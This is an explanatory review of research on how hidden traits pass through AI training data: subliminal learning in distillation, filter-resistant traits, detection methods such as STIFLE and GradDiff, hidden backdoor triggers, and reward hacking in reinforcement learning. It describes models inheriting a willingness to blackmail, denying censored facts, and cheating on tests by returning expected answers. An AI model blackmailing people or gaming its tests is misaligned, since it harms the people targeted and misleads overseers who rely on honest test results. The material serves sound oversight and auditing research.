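The pairs that taught OLMo 2 to comply with harmful requests were easy to interpret because each one showed a model complying or refusing. Example grounding depends on documents like these, but sometimes the documents that cause a behaviour contain no sign of it that a person could recognise.

This happens most clearly in distillation, where developers train one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. Developers often use distillation to pass on abilities, but the student can also inherit traits that no single answer displays.

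### Learning to like owls from numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues found an extreme case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise the main experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher to have a trait, such as a preference for owls.
2. The teacher writes something unrelated, such as continuations of random number sequences. The researchers discard anything that refers to the trait.
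3. They fine-tune a student on what remains.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it tends to name the teacher's.

An overseer reading the training data would see lines like "845, 778, 982". But a student model trained on those lines may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" if the teacher model that generated them had a preference for cats, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Misalignment can pass to a student in the same way, through worked solutions to maths problems.

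The student has to start from the same weights as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues proved that, when it does, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

A toy example shows why. Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have two parameters, a and b, which start at zero. A model's preference for owls is b, and the number it writes is a + 0.5b. Someone raises the teacher's b to 1, so the teacher now writes 0.5. The student trains on that number alone, with a loss of ½(number − 0.5)² and a learning rate of 0.4. One step raises the student's a by 0.2 and its b by 0.1. The student now has a slight preference for owls, because raising either parameter moves its output closer to the teacher's number.

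In a student with different wiring, whose output is a − 0.5b, the same step raises a by 0.2 but lowers b by 0.1, so its preference for owls weakens. In a real network, the starting weights determine how outputs depend on the parameters. The matrix J lists how fast each output changes with each parameter, and d is the small parameter change that gave the teacher its trait. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, a training step moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The dot product of this step with d is a positive multiple of |Jd|², which can't be negative. If they start from different weights, they have different Js, and the dot product can have either sign.

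*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, by Chauhan and Shah, describes an even more extreme case, in which a small image network trained on pure noise can inherit its teacher's ability to classify handwritten digits if student and teacher share the same starting weights.

The theorem doesn't determine how strong the effect will be, and its strength varies a lot in practice. Egan and colleagues passed on animal preferences through seven new kinds of task. Lists of names worked well for all nine animals they tried. With summaries of news stories, the preference for whales was passed on almost every time and the preference for giraffes not at all, and they don't explain why. They also note that the effect can vanish when the instructions given to the student differ between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a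 common method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Egan and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments, on a single model with 7 billion parameters.

An attribution method could still rank the number sequences by influence, since the texts don't need to share a topic for their gradients to be compared. But a person who read the top ten sequences would learn nothing about owls. The concept is easier to see inside the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that a single steering vector mediates the transfer in two open models. The student therefore has a concept vector that a researcher could examine, even though no example in its training data illustrates the concept.

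Knowing the teacher's trait isn't enough to tell what the student learned either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers preferences for 30 colours and found that students often acquire a related preference, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own.

### Traits that survive filtering

Something similar to subliminal learning happens between unrelated models, though subliminal learning itself may require shared weights. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Arthur Conmy fine-tuned a student on a teacher's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts. The student came from a different model family, which mostly rules out subliminal learning.

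The first trait was negative emotion. Google's Gemma 3 tends to write despairing replies when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Conmy removed every training example in which a language model judge found even a trace of negative emotion, but the student still expressed more negative emotion than one trained on answers from a Llama model. Combining several runs of the judge removed about twice as many examples as a single run, but only lowered the average score for negative emotion from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10.

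The second trait was a willingness to blackmail somebody in a test scenario from Anthropic. The teacher did so nearly every time and the student in about 5% of runs. After training on the teacher's answers, the student's rate was 26%. Conmy then dealt with the 844 prompts that involved role-play, which seemed the likeliest source:

| Treatment of the role-play examples | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
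| Kept | 25.8% |
| Deleted | 26.2% |
| Answers rewritten by a model that seldom blackmails | 8.7% |

Luo and colleagues found the same pattern with refusals, where rewriting influential examples worked and deleting them didn't. The student learned to blackmail just as well without the role-play answers, so they weren't necessary, and the last row doesn't show that they taught it to blackmail. The new answers may simply have taught it something better. These examples therefore don't drive the model's behaviour, even though changing them changes it.

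The third trait was denying facts that the Chinese government censors. A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples as sensitive, and removing them made no real difference. The student still denied about 35% of the documented facts it was asked about, compared with about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions on such topics, with honest answers, lowered the rate to about 5%. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that political material in general may be responsible, so the source may still be something a person can recognise.

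*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a post by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, reports the same problem in Google's Gemini. Using a different teacher for some of the prompts removed two inherited traits, but dropping those prompts did not. They don't know which examples are responsible. One explanation they consider, similar to the persona account of emergent misalignment, is that training makes the model more like whichever assistant would plausibly have written all the answers, and that assistant has the unwanted trait. On this view, every answer gives a little evidence about the writer, so removing the ones that obviously show the trait changes little.

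Conmy tested a simple version of this idea, in which the student learns that it is Gemma and then imitates what it has read about Gemma's behavior. He removed every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names and retrained the student. It no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just as gloomy. A less specific persona could still be causing the gloom.

Sometimes the answers show the relevant habit, but in a setting where it is harmless. In Koghuashvili (2026), *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, the teacher favoured gambles and sometimes made up reasons for choosing them. Students learned to rationalise breaking a rule against gambling even from dilemmas in which both options were allowed, where a judge searching the data for broken rules would find none.

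A document's effect may depend on the rest of the training data. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that the same examples can be nearly harmless when a model is trained on them alone but harmful when they are mixed with other data, so auditing them in isolation can be misleading.

### Naming a trait that nobody specified

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which trait to measure. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried to identify an inherited trait without knowing it in advance. They point out that a language model judge can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that the task is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the data set. To test their method, GradDiff, against a known answer, they used Phantom Transfer, an existing collection that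 has altered data sets from teachers with a hidden preference and clean ones for comparison. GradDiff is unsupervised, so it does not require anyone to specify which preference to look for.

*Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (Barlark, 2026), a satirical summary written by an AI, gives some further details, though its figures are second-hand. It reports that the hidden preferences were for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom, and that the same 12-billion-parameter Gemma model served as teacher and student. GradDiff produced features whose labels concerned US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. The labels from a competing method, ActDiff, fitted the preferences less clearly. The names suggest that GradDiff compares gradients and ActDiff compares activations.

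If Barlark's account is right, GradDiff identified the right area each time but not the preference itself. "Soviet history" doesn't show whether the student favors Stalin or was only trained on text about the period, and "devotional language" fits many religions. An overseer would still have to question the student, but she would know what to ask about, which is the hardest part when the trait is unknown.

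Rosser and colleagues also tried to weaken a known preference by replacing altered documents with clean counterparts. Barlark gives the share of the student's answers that mentioned the preferred subject after replacing just 1% of the documents:

| How the researchers chose the documents | Answers that mention the subject |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Language model judge | 54% |
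| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic, their new method | 31% |

Here, MAGIC found documents that mattered but that a language model reading the text mostly missed. The opposite happened with risky financial advice, where a judge removed nearly all of the bad examples and EK-FAC did little better than chance.

Locating the responsible data and explaining the concept are therefore separate tasks, although example grounding assumes that a method that does one also does the other. MAGIC's advantage over the judge suggests that the most influential documents don't look special to a reader. A developer can use them to repair the data, but an overseer probably won't learn what the student prefers by reading them. GradDiff, by contrast, gives her a name to investigate but no example showing what that name means to the model.

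The documents may show the preference, but too faintly for a quick reading to catch. Conmy raises the possibility that filters left some hints of the subject in the Phantom Transfer data. If so, a specialist who compared many altered documents with their clean counterparts might notice a slant. That would be weak grounding, since no single document would be enough to show the preference, but the data would still contain some evidence of it.

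Barlark also reports that the methods were slow and needed a lot of compute, that Phantom Transfer is an unrealistically favourable test, and that the first results in more realistic settings were negative. GradDiff's success on four planted preferences is therefore weak evidence that it would find whatever Gemini or Nemotron inherited.

### Reading the trait from the weights

Other methods look for the trait in the student itself rather than in the documents. STIFLE, proposed by Egan and colleagues, fine-tunes the same base model separately on several data sets from the same teacher. Each data set teaches a different task, but the teacher's trait should affect all of them about equally. STIFLE therefore looks for the direction in which the weights change most consistently across the fine-tuned models.

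Suppose that three data sets change the weights by 9, 1 and 5 units in a direction for some ability, and by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 units in the direction for the trait. The average change is 5 for the ability and 1 for the trait, so the average points mostly at the ability. The variances are about 10.7 and 0.02. STIFLE in effect divides each average by its variance, which gives about 0.5 for the ability and 50 for the trait. (With real weights, it multiplies the average change by the inverse of a matrix that describes how the changes vary together.)

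Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences. For each task, they computed the direction from nine other tasks and subtracted it from the student's weight changes. In every case they tested, subtracting it at some strength removed the preference without harming performance on the task. A much larger edit along the same line brought the preference back in exaggerated form, and the model began to mention the animal in reply to questions like "What is the capital of France?" An overseer could therefore learn the trait by reading the model's answers, without knowing in advance what to ask.

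Egan and colleagues' proof assumes that the trait is more consistent across data sets than any ability and that the tasks don't require it. STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait. If all the data sets teach the student to write short answers, for example, brevity could be the most consistent change. They therefore describe STIFLE as a screening procedure whose result a person has to interpret.

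*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a "weight lens" that needs only the base model and one student. It compares the student's weight changes with directions for candidate words and returns the word that fits best. The students had acquired preferences for art styles, patterns or colours from number sequences. Out of 30 candidates, the right word came first for 7 of 8 students with a style or pattern and for 14 of 15 with a colour, even though the colours never showed up in the images the students generated. This is impressive for a method that does not use the training data, but the candidate list has to include the right word. That is harder to ensure for a tendency to rationalise gambles, which has no obvious one-word name, than for a style like "stained glass".

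Activations can also reveal what fine-tuning was about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject. This method suits deliberately narrow training sets better than a set of 20,000 ordinary prompts.

For an unknown trait, these methods may well be more useful than a ranking of documents. But they can't identify which data a developer should fix, and any name they give the trait is a guess, like any other label. The overseer can check the name against the model's behaviour, but has no training examples to compare it with.

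### Hidden triggers

A trigger is a word or tag that makes a model misbehave whenever it appears in the prompt. The behaviour stays hidden in ordinary tests but is plain in the training examples, so the only difficulty is finding them. Kowal and colleagues found such examples for their toy model of children's stories by using changes in the model's features to choose what to trace.

They trained two series of crosscoders, which find features in activations. The first series began with the original model and clean text, switched to text with the trigger, and then switched to the altered model. The second switched the model first and the text second. Each crosscoder continued from the one before, so the researchers could compare each feature's direction before and after a switch. They kept the features whose directions changed a lot both when the model changed and when the text changed. A feature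 that only responds to unfamiliar text should change only with the text, so this selects features that represent what the altered model does with the trigger.

They then computed the influence of each training example on these features. Both series ranked the examples with the trigger far above the rest, and even the weaker one reached an average precision of 0.912. A person who reads the top of such a list repeatedly sees the same tag followed by a hostile reply, so in this case the data that attribution finds explains the behaviour.

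An auditor can use the method without knowing the trigger, but needs a copy of the model from before the training. The auditor also needs to know which data set to suspect, because the crosscoders have to train on that data separately from clean text. An auditor who receives only a finished model and one large mixture of data has neither. It is also unclear whether the comparison would work in a large model, where ordinary fine-tuning may change thousands of features at once.

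### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, there may be no training document to find. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The closest equivalent to a document is an attempt together with its score, and the text of the attempt alone doesn't show what the model learned from it.

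In a simple version, each attempt changes the parameters by

η · (reward − average reward) · ∇ log p(attempt),

where η is the learning rate and p is the probability the model gives the attempt. Suppose a model learns to program, and one attempt cheats by recognising the tests and returning the expected answers. It gets a reward of 1. If the average reward is 0.25, the factor in the middle is 0.75 and the model becomes more likely to cheat. If nearly every attempt already passes, the average is close to 1 and the same text has almost no effect. If a reviewer notices the cheating and gives a reward of 0 when the average is 0.25, the factor is −0.25 and the same text makes cheating less likely.

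This kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, matters for oversight because its effects can spread. Wang and colleagues found that a model became more deceptive after it learned to cheat. An overseer who traced such deception back to the training data would find code that contains no lies to a user, much as when training on insecure code leads to emergent misalignment.

Ordinary attribution also assumes a fixed data set, which reinforcement learning doesn't have, because each training sample changes the model and therefore the data it collects next (Hu and Wu, 2025). Their paper, *A Snapshot of Influence*, presents an attribution method for proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The method scores each record of the model's experience by comparing its gradient with the gradient of a target, either a particular action or the total reward. Hu and Wu used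 the scores to diagnose learning, follow how a behaviour forms over time, and filter out records during training.

These scores describe a record's immediate effect, which can hide where a behaviour began. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts per round and cheats once in the first. Rewarding the cheating triples its rate each round, so the model cheats 3 times in the second round and 243 times in the sixth. In the sixth round, a method that measures only immediate effects divides responsibility among those 243 attempts and misses the one five rounds earlier that started the cheating. Leaving out any one of the 243 would have little effect.

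*RL-IF* (2026) addresses this by estimating a sample's influence on learning over the following rounds, which would capture more of the first cheat's effect. But if the model cheats about once in 1,000 attempts anyway, another cheat would probably have started the same process a round or two later, so the first cheat started the behaviour but wasn't necessary for it.

Such scores are harder to check than scores for documents, because a model retrained without its first cheat would produce different attempts from then on. A retraining test would therefore measure the combined effect of removing one attempt and introducing thousands of new ones.

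An overseer may do better to target the conditions that keep rewarding a behaviour than any single attempt. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. In the programming example, the pressure comes from tests that accept memorised answers. A developer who learns this can fix the tests. If the developer only deletes the 243 attempts, the model will rediscover the trick as soon as it tries again.
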